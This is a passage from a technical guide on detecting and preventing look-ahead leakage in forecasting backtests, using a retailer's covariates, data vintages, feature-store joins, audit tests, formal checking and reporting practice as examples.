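Issue dates for weekly indicators are less exact because they are stored only as week numbers, which Delphi's software converts to the Sunday at the start of the week. The *V3/V4 to V5 Migration Guide* for Delphi's epidatr software gives an example. For flu-related emergency visits in Pennsylvania, the old interface dates the first available issue Sunday 3 November 2024. The new interface, which stores the exact day, dates it Friday 8 November. A backtest using the old date would have included this data in a decision made on Monday 4 November, four days too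 early.

The guide also prints the result of an old-interface query for the data as of 1 January 2025, but the rows it returned were issued in September 2026. The date format may be the cause. Weekly issues have six-digit codes such as 202637, which are all smaller than the number 20250101, so a simple comparison would admit all of them. The new interface returned rows from 27 December 2024. A one-line check of the issue dates in the output would have exposed the problem.

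The emergency-visit data cover weeks back to October 2022, but the earliest stored report is from April 2024. Nobody can therefore use this archive to rebuild what was known during the winter of 2022–23.

### Feature stores

Companies with many models often keep covariates in a *feature store*, a shared database that teams use both to train models and to run them live. Feature stores usually offer a *point-in-time join*, which takes a list of past decisions and attaches to each one the newest value of each covariate with a time stamp at or before the decision.

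The software compares two times but cannot check what the timestamp represents. If a team loads the retail sales table with the reference month as the timestamp, the point-in-time join returns 1.1% for 18 May, the same as the naive join. If the timestamp is the publication date but the store keeps only one value per month, the join returns −0.2%.

Newly invented covariates cause another problem. Suppose a team designs a covariate in August 2026, computes it for the past three years and stamps each row with the week it describes. The join will supply it to decisions made in 2024. This is harmless if the calculation for each week used only data available then, but nobody can tell from the stamps whether it did. Stamping every row August 2026 would be accurate, but the backtest could not then use the covariate for any earlier decision.

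Copying data between databases adds a delay. Jensen and Snodgrass (1996) point out in *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* that a fact stored in one database and later copied to another has several transaction times. Suppose the retailer's feature store loads new data every night at 02:00. The consumer-confidence index of 103.3 came out at 10:00 on Tuesday 24 November 2026, so a live model that ran at 15:00 that day would still have used October's 91.9. A join on the publication time would give the backtest 103.3. To reproduce the live system, the backtest has to join on the time the value arrived in the store the model reads.

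If nobody recorded when a value arrived, a join cannot recover that time. A release calendar can give approximate dates for official statistics, but not the values that later revisions replaced.

### When no vintages exist

Past data sometimes survives in print. The St. Louis Fed, for example, has scanned old statistical publications into an online library, which can supply the short snapshots that the as-seen strategy needs. Where no such record exists, a forecaster has four main options, all of which Alfalah recommends for electricity data.

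| Option | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lag each series until revisions have ended | An estimate of how long revisions last | Old inputs and a pessimistic backtest |
| Use only values that were already final | A recorded time at which each value became final | Old inputs, and gaps where the time is missing |
| Record first releases from now on | Storage and a process that runs reliably | No backtest on them for months or years |
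| Use today's values and declare it | Nothing | An error of unknown size |

A conservative lag can distort a backtest's measured error more than the leak it prevents. In the earlier weekly series, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock of variance 1. A backtest on corrected data gives an expected squared error of 1.00. If first releases contain errors with variance 0.1, using them as they stand gives 1.08. Lagging the series by four extra weeks to avoid revisions raises the measured error to 3.43. For series like GDP, no lag is safe, because benchmark revisions can change any past quarter.

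**Using only final values** guarantees that the forecaster could have had the numbers in the archive, but it can reject usable data. At the winter day-ahead auction in Britain, this rule rejects a GFS run 3.8 hours old and uses one 9.8 hours old instead. The vendor records one final time for each whole run, so the rule rejects a run even if its values for the next day had already stopped changing. From June to August 2024, between 81% and 100% of the runs based on ECMWF's models had no recorded final time, so the rule used runs several days old.

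**Recording from now on** is the only option that eventually produces exact data. The planners would need two years to collect the 104 weeks of their backtest, and a forecaster of quarterly GDP would need ten years to collect 40 quarters. But a few months of records can already show how far first releases typically are from later values. If the difference is tiny and revisions were no larger in the past, the planners can use the old, overwritten data with more confidence.

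Declaring the exposure is honest, but readers can't judge its size without a number. Comparing two downloads of the same history, as Alfalah did for British electricity data, is an easy way to get one, though it gives only a lower bound on the revisions.

Alfalah's principle for combining these options is "audit the past, record the future". Auditing means using whatever time stamps the archive has to find out which past inputs were available. This requires the right stamp. The careless query for weather forecasts uses the weather model's start time, which is a label, as if it were a transaction time in Snodgrass's terms.

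The forecaster can save each incoming file unchanged, with its arrival time by the forecaster's own clock, and without overwriting earlier files. If a vendor gives no publication times, a program can check for new data at regular intervals and record when it first appears. A daily check may date a value up to a day late, but this doesn't cause leakage. It also helps to record when an expected release doesn't appear, since a gap in the files could otherwise mean either that the agency published nothing or that the download failed.

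Alfalah also recommends saving the latest forecasts with their values shortly before every deadline. For the retailer, the equivalent is saving the full row of inputs the model receives each Monday at 08:30. That copy includes errors in the company's own processing, which an archive of official vintages would miss.

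## Auditing a forecasting pipeline for look-ahead

The rows the planners save at 08:30 each Monday record exactly what the model received, but only from the day the saving begins. For earlier Mondays in the backtest, the planners have to look for leaks in their tables and code. The tables are the best place to start, because date checks need no model and most tests of the code assume that the dates are right.

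### Checking the dates

The audit starts from a written deadline for data. The planners forecast at 09:00 New York time on Mondays and use nothing that reached them after 08:30. The deadline specifies New York time because a fixed cutoff of 13:30 UTC, which is correct only in winter, gives summer backtests an extra hour of data.

The planners then list each covariate's reference, publication and revision dates, and note whether their own table keeps the old values after a revision. Some errors are visible in the table itself:

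- If the publication date equals the reference date in every row, someone probably copied one column into the other.
- If the lag never varies, someone probably calculated the dates from a typical delay. The 2025 US government shutdown is a useful check here. A table that dates the September jobs report 3 October, and not 20 November, does not contain real release dates.
- If years of rows share one recent date, the column probably records when someone last loaded or updated the table.
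- If a series that the agency revises has only one value per month, the table has lost its history.

The planners can also count how often their usual query picks a value that was not yet public. With the consumer-confidence index dated on the first of each month, as in the earlier example, the query would have picked an unpublished value on 50 of the 52 Mondays up to 30 November 2026, assuming every release was on schedule. The exceptions are 31 August and 30 November, because those months ended on a Monday. For official retail sales, which come out in the following month, the query would have picked an unpublished value on all 52 Mondays.

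The count should cover at least a full year, because a leak can occur almost entirely in summer, as some did in Alfalah's electricity data.

### The electricity protocol

Alfalah arranged checks like these into an eight-step protocol for electricity data. An analyst can complete the protocol before fitting any model, and most of it also applies to the retailer.

| Step in the protocol | What the retailer does |
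|---|---|
| Store the time each forecast came out and the time its values became final; check the vendor at regular intervals if it gives neither | Logs the arrival of every release and weather forecast |
| Write deadlines in local time and convert them for each day | Converts 08:30 New York time separately for every Monday |
| State the action margin and show how the inputs change with other margins | Repeats the selection with margins from zero to two hours |
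| Choose forecasts by the time they became final, and use publication time as a check | Uses weather forecasts whose values had stopped changing by 08:30 |
| Remeasure delays regularly and track the age of the inputs | Records how old each covariate was on each Monday |
| Treat measured values separately, by lagging them or keeping first releases | Takes first releases of retail sales from an archive |
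| Save the latest forecasts and their values shortly before each deadline | Saves the whole input row |
| Report all of this, with the share of decisions for which the obvious query picks a different input | Reports the 50 Mondays out of 52 |

The analyst can select forecasts by two different times to check whether later changes to the values matter. If both times select the same forecasts, changes after the deadline cannot have affected the results. If they select different ones, the analyst reports how much the results differ.

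An auditor may not need to check every series separately. Alfalah found that the share of days with a leak differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points between wind, solar and demand, because the vendor makes all three forecasts from the same weather-model runs.

The protocol can find a value that the archive supplied too early, but not a leak that the planners' own code introduces afterwards, such as one caused by a centred average. Finding those leaks requires tests on the running pipeline.

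### Deleting everything after the decision

The planners delete all data that arrived after 08:30 on one past Monday, rerun the pipeline and compare the result with the full backtest's result for that Monday. If the two results differ, the code used later data.

In the earlier weekly series of 50, 50 and 80, the centred average for the middle week is 60. If the planners delete the third week, the code returns either 50 or an error, and both reveal the leak. They should compare the inputs as well as the forecasts, because a decision tree that splits only on whether the average exceeds 40 would make the same forecast from 50 as from 60.

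Freqtrade, a program for testing trading strategies, automates a similar comparison. According to its *Lookahead analysis*, it runs an ordinary backtest, reruns it separately for every purchase and sale, and reports any signals or indicators that changed. It checks only the trades that the strategy made, so a leaky rule that was never triggered can pass. For the same reason, the retailer's test should include unusual Mondays, such as those around Thanksgiving or after a missed release, when different parts of the code may run.

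*DataFlow* (Saggese and Smith, 2025) describes a system that runs the same code on historical data in one batch and on live data as they arrive. Saggese and Smith prove that if the code uses future data, the two results differ for some order of arrival. They suggest looking for such cases by cutting the history at many random points. If 5% of cuts expose a leak, 45 independent cuts have about a 90% chance of finding it.

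A mismatch can also occur without a leak if the cut removes too much of the past. For example, an exponential average that gives 90% of its weight to its own previous value needs about 131 observations to be accurate to one part in a million. Keeping all the earlier history avoids this false alarm.

Deletion catches centred averages, full-sample scaling, interpolation and whole-record decomposition. It doesn't measure how much they matter, so a harmless scaling step triggers the same alarm as a serious leak. It also misses several kinds of leak:

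- **Revised values.** An overwritten table still shows the revised figure after the planners delete the later rows, so both runs use the same wrong number and agree.
- **Wrong dates.** A November index dated 1 November survives a deletion that starts on 23 November.
- **Processing by the supplier.** Google scales a search index before the retailer receives it, so deleting rows from the downloaded file doesn't undo the scaling.
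- **Hindsight in the model.** Deleting rows does not change what a pretrained model has learned or which covariates an analyst chose.

### Replacing later values with noise

Some code fails or switches to a different calculation when an audit deletes rows that became known after the decision time. An auditor can instead keep the table's shape, replace the later values with random numbers, and rerun the forecast, which will not change if it is leak-free.

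*When Alpha Disappears* applied this test to stock forecasts for 2024 in the United States and China, using ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights. Scrambling the later data did not change the clean version's scores. In a version whose rolling averages reached three days into the future, it changed the normalized scores by 3.06 in the US data and 2.41 in the Chinese data.

The researchers also tested a leak within a single row. Each row held a share's opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volume for one day. The leaky backtest used the whole row to decide what to buy at that day's opening price. Scrambling later rows can't reveal this leak, so the researchers replaced every value in the row except the opening price with stand-ins available at the opening. The leaky version's Sharpe ratio fell by 35.35 in the US data and 20.43 in the Chinese data, while the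 clean version's changed only slightly. The retailer could have the same problem if a row counts web searches for all of Monday but the forecast is due at 09:00.

The noise has to be large enough to affect the forecast. If a model uses only whether next week's store visits will exceed 1,000, replacing 1,500 with 1,800 won't change the forecast. Running the test several times with extremely high and low values makes it less likely to miss such a leak. Like deletion, the test doesn't detect revised values or wrong dates.

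### Delaying a covariate by one more release

The deletion and noise tests rely on the table's dates to decide which values are late. To look for wrong dates, the planners can refit the model with older values than the most recent ones the rule allows and measure how much accuracy falls. Useful data often become less useful gradually as they age, but a leaked input can lose most of its usefulness as soon as the delay removes the values that nobody had at decision time.

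Suppose each week's value in a series is half the previous value plus a new shock of variance 1, and the planners forecast next week's value from the latest one. In the table's last column, each value is dated a week too early, so the backtest uses the outcome as an input to its own forecast.

| Extra delay | Expected squared error, correct dates | Expected squared error, dates a week too early |
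|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| One week | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Two weeks | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Three weeks | 1.33 | 1.31 |

With correct dates, the largest increase is 0.25. With wrong dates, the error rises by 1.00 and then by 0.25.

The pattern disappears in a slow-moving series. If each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus the shock, the errors with leakage are 0.00, 1.00, 1.98 and 2.94, which looks like the normal increase in error as data gets older. The test also misses leakage from revisions, because the older values in the file are revised too.

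A sharp drop in accuracy when a covariate is delayed is a reason to check its release times, but it doesn't prove a leak. In Alfalah's data, the large loss from using slightly older demand forecasts came mostly from the vendor's daily cycle, not from the forecasts' age. Testing several delays helps distinguish a cycle from a leak, because with a cycle, accuracy can recover at some longer delays.

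### Running leaky and clean versions side by side

Once the planners have found a leak, they can measure its effect by running the backtest with and without it and changing nothing else. *When Alpha Disappears* did this for five leaks, testing six kinds of model on large companies in the United States and China for each year from 2016 to 2024. The table shows the average change in the Sharpe ratio for the four nonlinear models. Without leaks, the ratio was between −0.20 and 0.93.

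| Rule changed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling averages include the next three days | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Buy at the opening price using the whole day's data | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Buy at the closing price that the signal also uses | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Scale the inputs on all years | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Link related companies using later returns | +0.10 | +0.11 |

Two of the leaks accounted for almost all of the inflation. Their effect on a model depended on its inputs. A simple rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days gained nothing from the centred averages, which it does not use, but its Sharpe ratio rose by 5 to 6 when it bought at the opening price. A team that tests a leak on only one model could therefore miss it.

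Small differences between the two versions may be luck. Alfalah estimated the uncertainty by resampling blocks of seven consecutive days 2,000 times, using the same days for both versions. The leak appeared to improve the accuracy of one solar forecast by 0.6%, but the 95% range ran from −1.0% to 2.2%, so there may have been no gain. For one demand forecast, the gain was 17.9%, with a range from 16.2% to 19.7%.

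Paired runs measure only the leaks that someone has thought to switch off. A flaw present in both versions barely affects the difference between them. The share benchmark, for example, does not fully rebuild the list of companies as it stood on each date, so survivorship bias could affect its clean results too. Because leaks can overlap, the planners also need a run with every repair applied.

### Comparing the backtest with live forecasts

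After the system has been live for a few weeks, the planners can rerun the backtest code for those weeks and compare the input rows it produces with the rows they saved. This catches wrong dates, revisions, slow data feeds and scaling by suppliers, because the saved rows hold the values the model actually received.

Comparing inputs reveals leakage much faster than comparing errors. In the earlier example with noisy first estimates, the leaky backtest had an expected squared error of 1.0, while the best leak-free forecast had 1.5. If everything is normally distributed, the gap in average error takes about 40 weeks to reach two standard errors. But as soon as the agency revises the retail sales figure, the planners can see that it differs from the one in the saved row.

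Saggese and Smith record when each data item became available to the system, then replay the items in their original order. They expect the replay to match the live results exactly. Their system can also delay each output for a fixed time to let late data arrive. They prove that this removes the effect of lateness if nothing arrives after the wait ends. The retailer can't wait past the order deadline, so data that arrive later must be left out of the forecast.

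A live comparison cannot show that earlier years are free of leakage, especially if release times have changed since then. It can also miss hindsight in a pretrained model, because the inputs may match perfectly in the live weeks even if the model learned 2020 outcomes in pretraining. The recall test described earlier is still needed for that. A mismatch can come from a fault in the live code instead of a leak in the backtest, but the planners need to find either one.

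### Proving that a pipeline cannot look ahead

A clean test result covers only the dates and changes that the analyst tried. Similarly, a program that scans source code for common mistakes can find only the kinds it checks for. Flox's *Detect lookahead bias in a strategy* describes a scanner that looks for instructions such as shifting a price column so that tomorrow's price appears in today's row. It calls the scanner a heuristic and a clean result "necessary, not sufficient".

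In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, Fonseca (2026) set out to prove that a pipeline has no leaks. The paper defines a pipeline as free of look-ahead if changing data that become available after a decision can never change that decision. The idea comes from computer security, where a program has non-interference if its secret inputs cannot affect its public outputs. In forecasting, the later data correspond to the secret inputs.

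Fonseca's checker reads the description of a pipeline without running it, and gives every quantity the latest availability date of anything that could affect it:

- A raw value takes the date on which it became available.
- A calculation takes the latest date among its inputs.
- A value that someone relabels with an earlier date keeps its original one.
- A value read from an archive as it stood on a past day takes that day's date.
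- A decision passes only if the resulting date is no later than the decision time.

For example, the change in consumer confidence from October to November 2026 has the same publication date as the November figure. Because that date is after 23 November, the checker would reject the change for a decision made that day, even if the planners' table lists it under 1 November.

The method works if availability dates do not depend on the data values. If the code can calculate when a figure becomes available from other figures, Fonseca proves that no program can correctly judge every pipeline. The proof runs as follows:

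1. Take any computer program and build a pipeline that runs one step of it each week.
2. In any week when the program has already stopped, the pipeline relabels next week's figure as available now and uses it in the forecast.
3. In any other week, the pipeline ignores that figure.
4. The pipeline therefore leaks if, and only if, the program eventually stops.
5. A perfect leak checker could then determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

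In this general case, finding one decision that changes when only later data change proves that a pipeline leaks, but no amount of testing can rule out leakage.

Fonseca argues that real pipelines don't need dates that depend on the data's values, because publication dates come from the data source. Even when a company announces bad results early, a backtest can read the recorded announcement date instead of calculating it from the results, so the backtest should remain checkable. For ordinary pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps, checking time grew almost in proportion to length.

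Fonseca compared the checker with a two-run comparison and a tiling test on 53 constructed pipelines, 33 of which had leaks. The two-run comparison, like the noise test, changes the data after each sampled date and checks whether the decision changes. The tiling test compares results from shifted windows of data.

| Method | Leaks missed (of 33) | False alarms (of 20 clean pipelines) |
|---|---|---|
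| Formal checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run comparison | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed the leaks to escape the tests, so these figures are not typical failure rates. Some leaks occurred only between the sampled dates, some depended on a threshold that the changed data did not cross, and some carried false early dates. Fonseca also wrote the versions of the two tests used in the comparison. However, the results show that a pipeline can pass both tests and still leak.

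All 15 false alarms came from pipelines that included a later value without letting it affect the result. Some subtracted the value from itself, and others passed it to a function that ignored it. The retailer would get such an alarm if its code calculated past sales as the total for all 104 weeks minus the total for the later weeks. The result doesn't depend on sales in the later weeks, but the checker doesn't simplify the formula. Fonseca proves that a checker that cannot look inside the calculations must reject such cases if it never misses a leak. The retailer can remove the alarm by adding up the past weeks directly.

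The guarantee holds only if the availability dates are correct, because the checker does not verify them. It would accept the November confidence index if the table gave its availability date as 1 November, or a revised growth figure stored with the date of its first release. The pipeline must also be written in, or faithfully translated into, Fonseca's notation, and the checker cannot inspect what a pretrained model has learned. Formal checking can therefore rule out leaks in the code only after the planners have used the date checks to establish when each value became available.

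### The retailer's audit

Suppose the planners audit the backtest a year later, starting with the decision made on Monday 23 November 2026. They find a problem with every covariate.

| Covariate | What the backtest used | Check that reveals it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions calendar | A discount that marketing added on 2 December | Compare with the saved row or the database's change log | Store each change with the date it was made |
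| Temperature | Measured temperatures from the target week | Delete later data, and the input disappears | Use archived forecasts published by 08:30 |
| Consumer confidence | November's 103.3, published the next day | Count unpublished values by release date | Use October's 91.9 |
| Official retail sales | A later correction to October's figure | Compare with the archived vintage | Use an as-of join on a table that keeps old values |
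| Web-search index | Numbers scaled by a later peak | Download the index again, ending before the decision | Download a separate window for each Monday |

Deleting all rows dated after the decision would have reliably revealed only the temperature leak. It would also have raised a false alarm by removing promotions the planners already knew about. With arrival times, the planners could delete the later discount and keep the rest of the plan.

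Past sales need the same audit, even though they are not a covariate. If Sunday's sales reach the database at noon on Monday, a live model forecasting that morning has to work without them, while the backtest includes them. Customer returns may also lower a week's recorded sales after the forecast is made.

The planners then repair the inputs one at a time, rerunning the backtest after each one, and finish with a run that includes every repair. If the promotions calendar has no change log, they cannot fully repair the older weeks, but they can run the backtest with and without the calendar to see whether their choice of model depends on it.

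### What a report should disclose

Many published backtests leave out details that a reader would need to check them. In Xia and colleagues' review of 80 trading systems, only 47 stated how and when trades took place, and 47 stated the trading costs. A written assurance that the data were correct on each date is also hard to verify. A useful report gives enough detail for someone else to rebuild the inputs:

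- the decision time with its time zone, the horizon and the action margin;
- each covariate's source, version and download date, and the rule that determined when it became available;
- whether the future values of covariates were forecasts issued at the time or later observations;
- the data used to scale, smooth, fill and select inputs, and the training cutoff of any pretrained model;
- the tests run and their results, including the share of decisions for which the obvious query picks a different input;
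- the version of the target used for scoring, and the accuracy of the same model without the covariates;
- any input whose earlier versions no longer exist, with an estimate of how much it may have changed.

Mellor and colleagues recommend similar disclosures for epidemic indicators, including the reporting delay and the extent of revisions, and suggest showing results with and without smoothing. They cite work by You and colleagues in which changing the smoothing method turned the correlation between the same two series from positive to negative.

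The retailer's entry for the promotions calendar could briefly state that no change history exists before November 2026, that the backtest used the final calendar for earlier weeks, and that removing the calendar raises the average error from, say, 8% to 9%. A reader would then know how much of the reported accuracy depends on an input that nobody can audit.
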